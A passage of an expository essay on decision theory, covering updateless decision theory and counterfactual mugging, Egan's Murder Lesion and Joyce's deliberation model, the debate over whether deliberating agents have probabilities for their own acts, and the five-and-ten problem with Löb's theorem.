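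This became known as *updateless decision theory*. As McAllister (2011) states it in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent calculates the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs, finds the best mapping, and gives the output it assigns to the input received. Dai's first version chose the output for one input at a time, and a later revision chose the whole mapping. The revision matters in the card game because, if Alice starts from "always show" and changes only one of her two responses, her average loss stays at 50 cents whichever one she changes. She finds the better policy only by changing both at once.

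An updateless agent still responds to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an agent draws from an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw it states a probability of red, and it earns a logarithmic score, which rewards accurate probabilities. The best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. Conditionalisation gives the same probabilities. The proof above applies here because the agent's statements don't affect the draws, and each score depends only on what the agent said after the draws it actually saw.

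The main argument for the theory is that it does better on average. Against opponents who understand her, an updateless Alice loses 25 cents a game, while an Alice who compares acts loses 50. An agent that compares acts would also pay in advance to become one that doesn't. LessWrong's page on the theory treats this as a safety problem because it would give AI systems an incentive to modify themselves, which is risky.

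A symmetrical version of the mugging makes the argument stronger, because a policy of paying does better however the coin lands. Omega asks for $100 on either result, and then gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900, while one that always refuses gains nothing.

### Paying for a possibility known to be unreal

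Critics ask why an agent that wants money should hand over $100 when it knows it will get nothing in return. The agent earlier valued paying at $4,950 only because it didn't know how the coin would land. Now it knows, and acting on the earlier estimate means ignoring a relevant fact. Critics can accept that signing a contract before the toss would have been rational, but they deny that the same reason applies to an agent that signed nothing.

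They also deny that better results prove better choices, as two-boxers do when asked why they aren't rich. Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, gives the same reply about a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the agent can see that taking both pays $1,000 more. The reply also applies to the symmetrical mugging, where Omega has already made its prediction when it asks for the money. The original mugging is harder for updateless theory because the payer doesn't end up richer.

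Readers of Nesov's post raised a different worry by inventing No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet one of the two, and No-mega has probability q. A policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − q) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000q dollars, so refusing is better when q is above about 33%. An updateless agent can handle this by weighing both predictors by their prior probabilities. But whether it should pay then depends on how likely it thought No-mega was before meeting either predictor, and it isn't obvious which moment's beliefs should count.

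*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that an agent can care about what would have happened under other decisions and still satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, if outcomes include those counterfactual results. An agent that valued the $10,000 it would have received on heads might therefore pay without being incoherent. But this doesn't answer the critics, because Nesov's agent wants only actual money.

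### Conditioning on "if I observe o, I do a"

An evidential agent that wants to be updateless also has a technical problem. It should condition on the claim that it does a if it observes o, without conditioning on o itself, but the usual rule covers only events. In *Conditioning on Conditionals*, Garrabrant (2017) looks for the distribution Q that assigns probability 1 to a given o and is otherwise as close as possible to the old distribution P. The measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, D(P‖Q) = Σ P · log(P / Q), which is zero when the two distributions are the same. Garrabrant gets three candidate definitions because the divergence isn't symmetric and there is more than one way to take the limit it requires.

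Suppose there are two observations and two acts, and each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. The agent conditions on "if I observe o₁, I do a₁". Two of the definitions delete the combination of o₁ with a₂ and divide its probability equally among the other three, so the probability of o₁ falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The definition Garrabrant prefers moves all of the deleted probability to o₁ with a₁, so the probability of o₁ stays at 1/2.

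In the card game, deleting worlds would make Alice's plan for low cards seem to be strong evidence that she will draw a high one. Suppose she thinks she is 90% likely to hide a low card. To evaluate showing it, she would delete the worlds in which she has a low card and hides it, which have probability 0.45. The probability of a low card would then fall from 1/2 to 0.05 / 0.55, or 1/11. Garrabrant's definition avoids this absurd result.

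However, the definition doesn't lead Alice to hide her card. It leaves the high-card worlds unchanged, including Bob's probability in them, so her plan affects only what happens when the card is low. She therefore chooses the act with the highest E[U | a, o], as if she had conditionalised in the ordinary way. Garrabrant notices a related problem with transparent boxes, where the agent comes to believe that it can never affect the probability of its own observation. One possible repair is to count the predictor's model of the agent as another instance of the agent, and condition all the instances at once. Alice would then treat Bob's model of her as changing with her plan, and would hide the card. Garrabrant finds this unsatisfying because the agent would have to know in advance where all its instances are.

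### What it takes to observe something

Garrabrant later approached the problem from the other side, by asking when an agent may safely act on what it sees. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, describes each possible world by the values of several independent factors, much as two coordinates describe a point on a map. Two features of the world are *orthogonal* if no factor helps to determine both. An agent *observes* an event E, relative to the things it cares about, if

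1. its choice is orthogonal to whether E happens, and
2. given that E doesn't happen, its choice is orthogonal to everything it cares about.

When the definition is met, the agent can assume E without risk, even if E is false, because its choice can't affect whether E happens and makes no difference if E doesn't.

The transparent-boxes case violates condition 1, because the predictor decided whether to fill the box by forecasting the agent's choice. Nesov's counterfactual mugging violates condition 2, because the choice to pay on tails affects how much money the agent gets on heads. By this definition, the agent in counterfactual mugging has not observed that the coin landed tails.

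Alice has not observed her low card either, even though she is looking at it, because her choice about low cards affects her loss with high ones. Whether she has observed it depends on Bob. If he knew nothing about her and stated a probability of 1/2 whenever she hid a card, both conditions for observing it would hold. She could then show low cards and hide high ones, losing only 12.5 cents on average.

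To cover several possible observations, Garrabrant divides the agent into subagents that each observe one of them. This corresponds to choosing a policy's prescriptions one at a time, and the two conditions play the same roles as independence and separability in the proof. The definition therefore identifies the cases in which it is safe to compare acts. It doesn't prove that an agent should compare policies in other cases, and a critic could accept it and still show the low card. Garrabrant presents these applications as speculative, and suggests in one that real agents treat orthogonality as a simplifying assumption. For example, someone looking at a coin might assume that their choice makes no difference in worlds where it landed the other way.

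### An agent that cannot plan for everything

In updateless theory, an agent does what its earlier self would have chosen. Demski and Garrabrant object that this makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation. The number of policies alone is a problem, since an agent that will make ten yes-or-no observations and then choose between two acts has 2¹⁰²⁴ to compare, a number with more than 300 digits. More fundamentally, an agent smaller than its world has to think of new possibilities as it goes along, so its prior can't contain them all. The agent's own calculations also produce results it didn't plan for, including results about which policy is best.

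A bad prior is a further danger. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, notes that updateless theory works well in problems the prior considers likely but "in some senses, does not learn". For example, an agent whose prior gave No-mega a probability of 40% would refuse to pay Omega. Even after meeting Omega a hundred times and No-mega never, it would still refuse if it thought that No-mega rewarded agents who would refuse after such a history. An agent that conditionalised would have stopped worrying about No-mega long before then.

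One compromise is to update late. The agent conditionalises on its older observations, applies updateless reasoning to the recent ones, and moves the line between the two forward as time passes. It can then keep a secret during a card game without relying on its initial beliefs forever.

*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) deals with possibilities the agent had never thought of. When the agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it forms a new prior that includes that possibility and chooses the best policy under that prior. An agent that had never heard of Omega could ask what probability it would have given to tails had it known about the game, answer 1/2, and pay. But someone could exploit such an agent by selectively telling it about new possibilities. The essay proves that when awareness can grow, no rule can always be both optimal from the earlier standpoint and safe from exploitation.

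Demski (2025) made a more concrete proposal in *Geometric UDT*, though Demski doesn't consider it perfect. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a bargain. If they can't agree, the agent follows the policy that updates in the ordinary way. Otherwise, it picks the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback. Suppose one policy gains 9 under one hypothesis and 1 under another, while a second policy gains 4 under each. The agent chooses the second policy because its product is larger (16 against 9), even though its total is smaller (8 against 10). This prevents one hypothesis from dominating the choice just because its stakes are high.

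The bargain depends on how the agent divides its prior. If a single hypothesis covers both ways Omega's coin could land, paying gains $4,950 under that hypothesis. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying loses $100 under tails, so the agent has no bargain to make and refuses.

Another approach still compares acts but makes the agent unsure of its own policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a learning agent that considers many programs that might be its universe, each of which includes the agent. When the agent conditions on an act, it also learns about which policy it is running. In the symmetrical mugging, such an agent could take its willingness to pay on tails as evidence that it would have paid on heads, and so expect the $10,000. It would still refuse Nesov's original offer, because it has conditioned on tails, where no policy earns it anything.

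## The Murder Lesion: when leaning towards an option makes it look worse

An agent that is unsure what it will do can learn something about the world by noticing which way it leans. In a case the philosopher Andy Egan published in 2007, whatever the agent learns this way counts against the act it is leaning towards.

An assassin is deciding whether to shoot King Alfred. If she kills him, his brother will take the throne and begin a golden age, which is worth 10 to her. If she shoots and misses, Alfred will have her tortured, which is worth −10. If she doesn't shoot, nothing changes, which is worth 0. Some people have a brain lesion that gives most of them the nerve to kill but also makes their hands tremble, so they always miss. Of the people in the assassin's position, 30% have the lesion, and 70% of those shoot. Only 10% of the people without it shoot, but they never miss. The numbers come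 from Joyce (2009), *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*.

| | She has the lesion | She doesn't have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shoot | −10 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

The probability that she has the lesion and shoots is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the probability that she doesn't have it and shoots is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Her probability of shooting is therefore 0.28. If she shoots, the probability that she has the lesion is 0.21 / 0.28 = 0.75, and if she refrains, it is 0.09 / 0.72 = 0.125.

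An evidential agent uses the first of these figures, so shooting scores 10 − 20 × 0.75 = −5. Refraining scores 0, so she should refrain. A causal agent uses her present probability of a lesion, because shooting can't give her one. Shooting scores 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4, so she should apparently shoot. Egan thinks only refraining is rational, and so considers the case a counterexample to causal decision theory.

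In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent can ignore what her choice reveals, because taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor did. The assassin has to consider what her choice reveals, because shooting is better than refraining only if she doesn't have the lesion. Evidence about the lesion is therefore also evidence about what her shot would cause.

### Neither act is ratifiable

An act is *ratifiable* if it still looks best once the agent supposes that she has irrevocably decided on it. These are the assassin's causal scores on each supposition:

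| What she has decided | Probability of a lesion | Score of shooting | Score of refraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 0.3 | 4 | 0 |
| To shoot | 0.75 | −5 | 0 |
| To refrain | 0.125 | 7.5 | 0 |

Deciding to shoot makes refraining look better, and deciding to refrain makes shooting look better, so neither act is ratifiable.

This is consistent with the rule that an agent can't expect the value of a fixed option to fall. The two later scores of shooting, weighted by the assassin's act probabilities, average 0.28 × (−5) + 0.72 × 7.5 = 4, which is its present score. Joyce reports that Frank Arntzenius connects a ban on choices one will regret with the principle that one's present desires should match the average of one's later ones. The assassin's valuation of shooting satisfies that principle, but she knows she will regret whichever act she decides on.

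Tossing a coin doesn't help her. If she lets a fair coin decide, and doing so is no evidence about the lesion, the probability of a lesion is still 0.3, so the coin is worth 2 while simply shooting is worth 4. She would then prefer to shoot without tossing the coin. The same is true of any other random mixture of the two acts. In game theory, under the usual assumptions, some mixture is always ratifiable, but a mixture there can affect what the agent should expect from an opponent, whereas hers doesn't change the probability of a lesion.

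Death in Damascus is the symmetrical version of this problem. A man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo. Death has predicted which, with 90% accuracy, and is waiting there. The man survives, which is worth 10, only if he goes to the other city. If he becomes sure that he will go to Aleppo, a causal agent should value Aleppo at 1 and Damascus at 9. If he becomes sure of Damascus instead, the values swap. An evidential agent values each city at 1 from the start and has no preference. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* uses the case to illustrate unstable decisions, and notes that a "mean demon" problem in a 1982 paper by Skyrms has the same form.

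### Deliberating until the scores are equal

Egan assumes that an agent who follows causal decision theory must act on her first set of scores. Joyce denies this. On his view, the theory tells her how to evaluate her acts given what she believes now, but she shouldn't act on that evaluation until she has used all her evidence about what her acts would cause. She should also be able to act on the evaluation while believing that she will do what looks best.

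The first score of 4 fails both tests because it depends on the assassin having only a 0.28 probability of shooting. But if shooting looks best and she expects to act rationally, she should think she will probably shoot. That belief is evidence of a lesion, which lowers the score.

Joyce therefore has her go on deliberating, following a model from a 1990 book by Skyrms. At each step, the agent compares every act's score with her present expectation, the average weighted by act probabilities. She raises the probability of acts that score above this average and lowers the probability of those that score below it. Then she works out what her new inclination tells her about the world, rescores the acts, and repeats. One rule of this kind is

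new P(a) = P(a) × score of a / present expectation

The rule needs positive scores, so the calculation below adds 10 to every utility. A different constant would change the size of the steps but not where they end. The scores in the table are on the original scale, where refraining is always worth 0.

| Step | Probability of shooting | Probability of a lesion | Score of shooting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
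| Start | 0.28 | 0.30 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.1 |
| Limit | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |

If x is the probability of shooting, the probability of a lesion is 0.75x + 0.125(1 − x), and the score of shooting is 7.5 − 12.5x, which is zero when x is 0.6. An assassin who starts out 90% sure of shooting would also end up at 0.6. For the man choosing between Damascus and Aleppo, the options tie when each has a probability of 0.5. Newcomb's problem has no tie because taking both boxes scores higher at every step, so a causal agent who uses this procedure becomes ever more certain of taking both.

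The table keeps the probability of the lesion fixed at 0.75 given shooting and 0.125 given not shooting. Joyce calls this *free* updating. The assassin treats her growing inclination as evidence about herself and stops relying on the population figures for how the lesion affects behaviour. When the two options tie, she thinks that someone like her would shoot 90% of the time with the lesion and 30% without it.

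Joyce prefers *constrained* updating, which keeps the population figures of 70% and 10% fixed and lets the other probabilities change. The probability of shooting is then 0.1 + 0.6 × P(lesion). The scores are still equal when the probability of a lesion is 0.5, but her probability of shooting is now 0.4. The constrained assassin assumes she is typical, so if she doesn't have the lesion, her chance of shooting is still only 10%. This suits someone who sees her choice as partly an effect of the lesion, but Joyce admits he has no principled argument against free updating. Oddly, constrained updating also means that the assassin can never be more than 70% sure she will shoot, even if she has made up her mind to do it.

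### What a tie leaves undecided

At the tie, both acts score 0, and Joyce concludes that the assassin may rationally do either. In his words, decision theory "evaluates states of mind, not actions". On this view, Egan is wrong to say that causal decision theory tells the assassin to shoot, and also wrong to say that refraining is the only rational act.

Joyce does find some support for refraining, because a rational assassin ends up leaning towards it, with a probability of 0.6 against 0.4 for shooting, though not strongly enough to make shooting irrational. But this result depends on constrained updating. Under free updating, she ends up leaning towards shooting by the same margin. This leaning is the only guidance left once the scores are equal, and its direction depends on whether updating is constrained or free, which Joyce leaves open.

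Shooting also remains permissible when the torture is made worse, although that change ought to matter. Suppose the torture is worth −40 instead of −10. The expected utility of shooting is now 10 − 50 × P(lesion), so the tie with refraining moves to a lesion probability of 0.2. Under free updating, the assassin is then 12% likely to shoot, and she may still rationally do so. Yet three in four of the people who shoot have the lesion, so shooters average 10 − 50 × 0.75 = −27.5, while those who refrain get 0.

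Joyce accepts that the agent will regret her choice, but sees nothing wrong with this if she would regret every option. A strict rule against making a choice she knows she will regret would forbid both acts. A milder rule, which applies only when she has an option she wouldn't regret, doesn't apply here. This is a fair answer if her choice is final. If she notices her finger tightening and can still lower the gun, she has new evidence that she has the lesion and a reason to deliberate again.

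In a harder version of Death in Damascus, the man can buy, for a price worth 1, a coin whose toss Death can't foresee, and let it choose the city. He then has an even chance of survival, so buying the coin is worth 5 − 1 = 4. But the two cities' causal scores add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more, whatever he believes about where Death is waiting. A causal agent therefore never buys the coin, before deliberating or after. People who choose a city themselves survive 10% of the time and average 1, compared with 4 for those who buy the coin. Arif Ahmed published an example of this kind in 2014. *Cheating Death in Damascus* argues from Ahmed's counterexample that causal decision theory considers too few ways in which things might depend on a choice. The paper uses this to motivate *functional decision theory*, on which an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere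 that procedure is used, including in a predictor's model of it.

It is unclear how much Egan's case adds to the older dispute. Ahmed (2010), an evidentialist, argues in *Smokers and psychos* that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute causal decision theory, cases like Egan's don't either. *Egan and Agents* instead presents a dilemma, with counterexamples to both causal and evidential decision theory. It proposes keeping the evidential formula but changing the probabilities that go into it. When an act would be misleading evidence, the agent uses fictitious conditional probabilities that are the same for every act.

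Ahmed seems right about the evidence from results. The assassin who shoots at the tie and the man who refuses the coin both do worse on average than people who choose otherwise, but causalists have already explained, in Newcomb's problem, why they don't judge a choice by its average results. Egan's case adds that the causal score itself depends on how likely the agent thinks she is to perform the act.

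### A bet on one's own choice

The procedure works only if the assassin assigns a probability to shooting while she is deciding whether to shoot. Spohn and Levi think she has no use for such a probability.

Spohn's argument starts from the usual way of measuring a belief, which is to see what bets someone will accept. Suppose an agent is choosing between A, worth 10, and B, worth 9, and someone offers it a bet on B that costs 1 and returns 3. If the agent takes the bet and does B, it gets 9 + 2 = 11, which is better than 10. So it accepts the bet and does B, however sure it was of doing A. If it had accepted the same bet on a horse, we could infer that it gave the horse more than a one-in-three chance of winning, but we can't infer from its bet on B how likely it thought it was to do B.

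Changing the size of the bet can change the agent's decision even when the odds stay the same. If the bet costs 0.30 and returns 0.90, B is worth only 9.60, so the agent declines and does A. As Rabinowicz reconstructs the argument in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, a bet on one's own act is attractive because of the size of the gain, whatever the odds. There are therefore no odds at which the agent is willing to take either side, so its bets can't be used to measure its probability for the act.

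Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, find the same limit in Frank Ramsey's method of defining degrees of belief by choices between gambles. A gamble on whether the agent will accept another gamble adds a prize to one of the acts. Ramsey wrote in 1929 that what one does now is something to make true rather than to find out.

Spohn also argues, more simply, that an agent chooses the act it likes most, whatever that act's probability. Act probabilities therefore don't affect the choice, and there is no reason to suppose that the agent has any.

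Levi (2007) reaches a stronger conclusion about betting in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Suppose the agent prefers A to B and can also bet on A. It now has four options, since it can do either act with or without the bet. If the bet returns 3, the agent loses nothing by paying up to 3 for it and doing A, so it should be willing to pay the full 3. If bets measure probabilities, the agent must be certain that it will do A.

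Levi adds a second premise, that an act isn't available to an agent who is certain not to perform it. Together, the two premises imply that only the best acts are ever available. The advice to choose the best act would then never rule out an available act, which Levi considers fatal to any worthwhile account of rational choice. To avoid this, he denies that a deliberating agent should assign probabilities to its options.

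This would drastically change the Murder Lesion. An assassin who knows that she has the lesion with probability 0.3, and how often people with and without it shoot, can calculate a probability of 0.28 that she will shoot. To have no probability for shooting, she would have to give up one of the facts that define her problem. Levi makes the same point about Newcomb's problem and concludes that such cases aren't proper decision problems.

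Suppose she assigns no probability to shooting and keeps only the probability of a lesion given each act. She then can't have an overall probability of a lesion, because it would fix her probability of shooting. So her causal score for shooting could be anything from −5 to 7.5. Levi thinks the theories that survive are those that score an option by the probabilities of its consequences given that the agent takes it. On such a theory, shooting would still score −5 and she should refrain.

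### Probabilities without bets

Rabinowicz accepts that agents can't have ordinary betting odds for the acts they are choosing between, but concludes only that beliefs and bets are less closely connected than Spohn and Levi suppose. The bet on B was a sure gain only because the agent was certain to do B after accepting it. But betting on an act isn't the same as deciding to perform it, and if the agent took the bet and then did A, it would lose its stake and end up with 9. If it thinks it would do B with probability q after betting, then betting is worth 11q + 9(1 − q), which is more than 10 only if q is above one half. So whether the agent should accept the bet depends on what it believes about its own later choice.

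Levi replies that "take the bet and do B" is a single option, and that an agent who controls its acts cannot have this doubt. An agent that considers the bet by itself is no longer deliberating about B. This reply is convincing for an agent that decides about the bet and B together. But it does not refute Rabinowicz's main point, because an agent could have a probability that no bet reveals.

Spohn's argument also has a version that doesn't assume certainty. Offering an agent a bet on B makes her more likely to do B, so her response can't reveal how likely she was to do B before the offer. Rabinowicz objects that the same reasoning would rule out probabilities for future choices, which most philosophers, Levi included, accept. A large enough bet on what someone will do next year may also change what she does. If she forgot the bet as soon as she took it, it wouldn't affect her later choice,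 and her response to the offer would measure her belief. This can't happen with a present choice because she has no time to forget the bet before she acts.

Rabinowicz also designs an arrangement that would reveal an act probability without giving the agent a motive to do or avoid the act. The agent promises to trade a bet on B at a stated price, with no idea whether it will have to buy or sell. Suppose the bet returns 3 if the agent does B, and the agent gives B a probability of 0.2, so the bet is worth 0.60. The agent would expect to lose if it bought at a higher price or sold at a lower one. If it judges the promise by the worse of the two sides, it will accept only at a price of 0.60. Rabinowicz concedes that this would rarely work in practice, since any hint about which side the agent will get would give it a reason to do B or to avoid it.

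He also disputes Spohn's claim that act probabilities are useless. An agent can use them to save time, by thinking less about unattractive options it is unlikely to choose. They also help to explain why the man bound for Damascus keeps changing his mind. Besides, someone may have had good evidence yesterday about what she will choose today, and beginning to deliberate doesn't undermine that evidence. So even if her probability for that choice were useless, she would need some other reason to abandon it.

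Levi's later paper narrows the disagreement. He accepts there that an agent can coherently have act probabilities while deliberating, but he claims they are idle, because the agent can't use them to work out expected values or fair bets without making the rules of choice empty. The assassin seems to be a counterexample, since her act probability changes how likely she thinks it is that she has the lesion, and so changes the score of shooting. Levi could reply only by rejecting her problem, as he rejects Newcomb's.

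### Joyce's self-fulfilling beliefs

In a 2002 paper that Liu and Price quote at length, Joyce replies to Levi that an agent needs beliefs about her own decisions to understand how they lead to acts. Such beliefs are unusual because they can make themselves true. As the agent deliberates, her confidence that she will decide on A rises or falls with how good A looks, and when she becomes certain that she will decide on A, she has decided. In 2007 Joyce added that a deliberating agent who regards herself as free may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do.

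But Joyce agrees with Spohn that act probabilities can't justify a choice. "I am likely to do A, so I should do A" is always a bad argument. Joyce's 2002 paper rules out this argument by barring an act's probability from the calculation of any act's expected utility.

The Murder Lesion is a problem for that rule because the score 7.5 − 12.5x depends on x, the probability of shooting. The most natural way to reconcile the two papers is to distinguish evidence from reasons. The assassin's inclination to shoot is evidence about her aim, just as a tremor in her hand would be, and her aim affects what shooting would cause. But the likelihood that she will shoot is not in itself a reason for or against shooting. Constrained updating is harder to reconcile with her freedom to ignore evidence about what she will do, because it keeps the probability she assigns to shooting between the frequencies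 found in other people.

### What an onlooker can know

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek defends act probabilities without reservation. He argues that denying them creates gaps in an agent's beliefs that damage the foundations of probability theory. Liu and Price quote his main objections in *Heart of DARCness* (2019). Someone who thinks this morning that she is 50% likely to choose red wine tonight would lose that probability when she began to choose and regain one when she finished, and neither change would come from conditionalising on evidence. The gaps would also spread to events that depend on her choice. If Hájek's wife would worry if he went to Iraq but not if he went to Italy, he couldn't have a probability for her worrying while he was choosing between them.

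In one of Hájek's examples, someone studies an unnamed agent's situation, forms probabilities for what that agent will choose, and then discovers that she is the agent. Hájek finds it odd that her probabilities should vanish at that moment, when she has, if anything, better evidence than an onlooker.

Liu and Price reply that gaps like these are common in anyone who needs time to think. An airport arrivals board shows no arrival time while its flaps are turning. Similarly, if Miss Marple was 75% sure at lunch that the butler did it, and is now pacing the garden considering new evidence, saying that she is 75% sure would be misleading. Deliberation is also a process of updating, so an agent may have no settled probability until deliberation ends. This answers the objection that gaps are bizarre, but it doesn't show that they are unavoidable, since a faster thinker would have shorter ones.

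Liu and Price's deeper argument draws on the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks me whether I believe it is raining, I consider the weather, not my own mind. Moran calls this *transparency*, and Liu and Price apply it to choice. Suppose a guest house owner asks a guest whether she will have toast, and then whether she expects to order it. While the guest is making up her mind, she can answer the second question only by answering the first. She could have forecast her order from past breakfasts, but if she relied on such a forecast now, she would stop deciding. She learns what she will order by deciding, and she knows it before anyone else does.

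Liu and Price illustrate the limits of this claim with a phone that predicts its owner's choices. Someone who counts the phone as part of the agent can say that the agent has act probabilities while it deliberates. Liu and Price prefer to use "agent" only for whatever takes responsibility for the decision, which excludes the phone. They think much of the dispute comes from such differences over words, and that Joyce and Levi disagree less than either supposes. Both Joyce and Levi accept that deliberating gives someone knowledge of her choice that doesn't rest on prior evidence about what she will do. Joyce calls the resulting state a belief, while Ramsey would have called it an intention.

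On this view, the assassin can follow her procedure if she takes it one step at a time. She can form a tentative intention to shoot, notice that she has it, treat it as evidence of a lesion, and then deliberate again. But she can't settle what she will do by consulting statistics while she is deciding. That fits free updating better than the constrained updating Joyce prefers, because free updating lets her inclination override the statistics about other people.

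### When the odds are against one's own resolution

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, objects that Hájek's examples are too easy. Choosing a wine is usually enough to get it, but many decisions are hard to carry out. Following Berislav Marušić, she describes someone who is thinking of running a marathon and has kept only 30% of past resolutions to exercise. If he goes by his record, he will expect to give up, and it is hard to see how he could sincerely resolve to run. If he believes he will succeed, he seems to be ignoring his evidence.

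She compares him with a runner who would certainly do the training but has only a 30% chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but the runners should think about their situations differently, because the first controls whether he trains and the second has no control over the lottery. If the first runner treats giving up as bad luck that might happen to him, he is mistaken about what he controls, and the mistake may cause him to fail.

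But Vavova thinks he should still take the 30% into account. It shows that the training will be hard, so he should plan for that, just as a smoker who knows how many people fail to quit should arrange support first. She holds that deliberation *complicates* prediction. An agent may have and use probabilities for its own acts, but they play a different role for the agent than for an onlooker.

She admits that she hasn't worked out what that role is. One suggestion is that the runner could accept a 30% objective chance of success and still be more confident than that, which breaks a widely accepted rule that confidence should match the known chance. Another is that his record is weaker evidence than the lottery odds, so he should be less sure that 30% is the right estimate. Either suggestion might help the runner, but neither obviously helps the assassin, who controls whether she pulls the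 trigger but not whether her hands tremble. When predicting the trembling, the assassin has reason to treat the statistics as an onlooker would.

The positions differ in what they let an agent believe about the options it is now choosing between:

| Position | What the agent may believe while deliberating |
| --- | --- |
| Weak thesis, as Rabinowicz states it | It may give an option any probability except 0 and 1. |
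| Weak thesis, as Levi states it | It must regard every option as possible, though it may give one a probability of 0. |
| Strong thesis, held by Spohn and Levi | It should give its options no probabilities. Levi allows certainty that it will take one of them. |
| Joyce | It may give its options probabilities, but an act's being likely never justifies choosing it. |
| Rabinowicz and Hájek | It may give its options probabilities, and these can be useful. |
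| Liu and Price | It may have probabilities that come from its own deciding, but not from evidence about what it tends to do. |
| Vavova | It may use evidence about what it tends to do, but not in the way an onlooker would. |

Levi's version of the weak thesis relies on a distinction between having probability 0 and being impossible. An endless series of fair coin tosses could all land heads, though the probability of this is 0. The distinction matters for scoring acts because conditioning on an act means dividing by its probability, which can't be done when that probability is 0. Skyrms's procedure avoids the problem by lowering the probability of a poor act gradually instead of setting it straight to 0. Another solution, which Ramsey favoured, is to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division. The assassin can then still ask what would follow if she shot,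 even when she is almost certain that she won't. An agent that had proved it would not shoot, however, would have ruled the act out altogether.

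## Five dollars or ten: an agent that can prove what it will do

The assassin could still ask what would happen if she shot, because she was never completely certain that she wouldn't. A computer program that can read its own source code may have no such doubt. Suppose it must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, cares only about money, and gives probability 1 to everything that logic can establish. Its code and situation determine what it will do, so it is certain of its choice before making it.

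If it is certain that it will take the $5, it can't work out what the $10 is worth. By the usual definition of conditional probability,

P(gets $10 | takes the $10) = P(gets $10 and takes the $10) / P(takes the $10) = 0 / 0

which has no value. The same is true of every other outcome, so E[U | takes the $10] is undefined, and the agent has nothing to compare with the $5. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this as the *five-and-ten problem*. LessWrong's page *5-and-10* gives an informal version, in which the agent supposes that it takes the $5, remembers that it always takes the larger sum, and concludes that $5 must be more than $10.

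An agent could treat conditional probabilities as basic, as Ramsey favoured, to avoid dividing by zero. But it could then give the $10 any value, even zero, and never find out it was wrong. An agent that reasons by proof can do worse, because logic itself can lead it to the wrong value.

### An agent that searches for proofs

Demski and Garrabrant describe two short programs, an agent and a universe, each of which can refer to the other's source code. The universe pays 5 if the agent outputs 5, and 10 if the agent outputs 10. The agent works like this:

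1. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I output 5, the universe pays x, and if I output 10, the universe pays y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it outputs 5.
3. Otherwise, it outputs 10.

If the search is long enough, this agent always takes the $5. The design looks sensible because the agent takes the $5 only if it can prove that the $5 is better. In the discussion of *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), an online version of the same chapter, Demski says that someone once seriously proposed a very similar agent.

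The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □X for "X is provable". For any statement P,

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can also prove P. According to an article in Inference, Löb was answering a question from Leon Henkin, who had asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. The theorem implies that it is. The theorem is surprising because, in a system that proves only truths, "if P is provable, then P" is true for every P, yet the system can prove this statement only when it can also prove P.

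Now let P be the statement "if I output 5, the universe pays 5, and if I output 10, the universe pays 0".

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds this proof, or another in which x is greater than y, and outputs 5.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't output 10. In logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so "if I output 10, the universe pays 0" is true.
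5. Both halves of P are true, so P is true. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.
6. The agent's formal system can prove everything in steps 1 to 5, because it has the source code of both programs. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical error. Because it doesn't take the $10, "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true, but so is "if I take the $10, I get a million dollars". Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's proof spurious, and use *spurious counterfactual* for the wider problem of an agent that wrongly rates an act as poor only because it won't take that act.

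Searching longer doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof. The agent could also prove that taking the $10 pays $10, but this wouldn't contradict what it had already proved. Together, the two results would only imply that it won't take the $10. The agent can't learn from experience either, since it never takes the $10.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited proof searches. The argument therefore probably applies to real programs too, even though they can't search forever.

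### Why the agent favours the $5

The same argument doesn't prove the opposite, that the $10 pays 10 and the $5 pays nothing. The agent takes the $5 if it finds a certain kind of proof, and takes the $10 only if it fails to find one. To prove that it will fail, it would have to prove that its formal system is consistent, and Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

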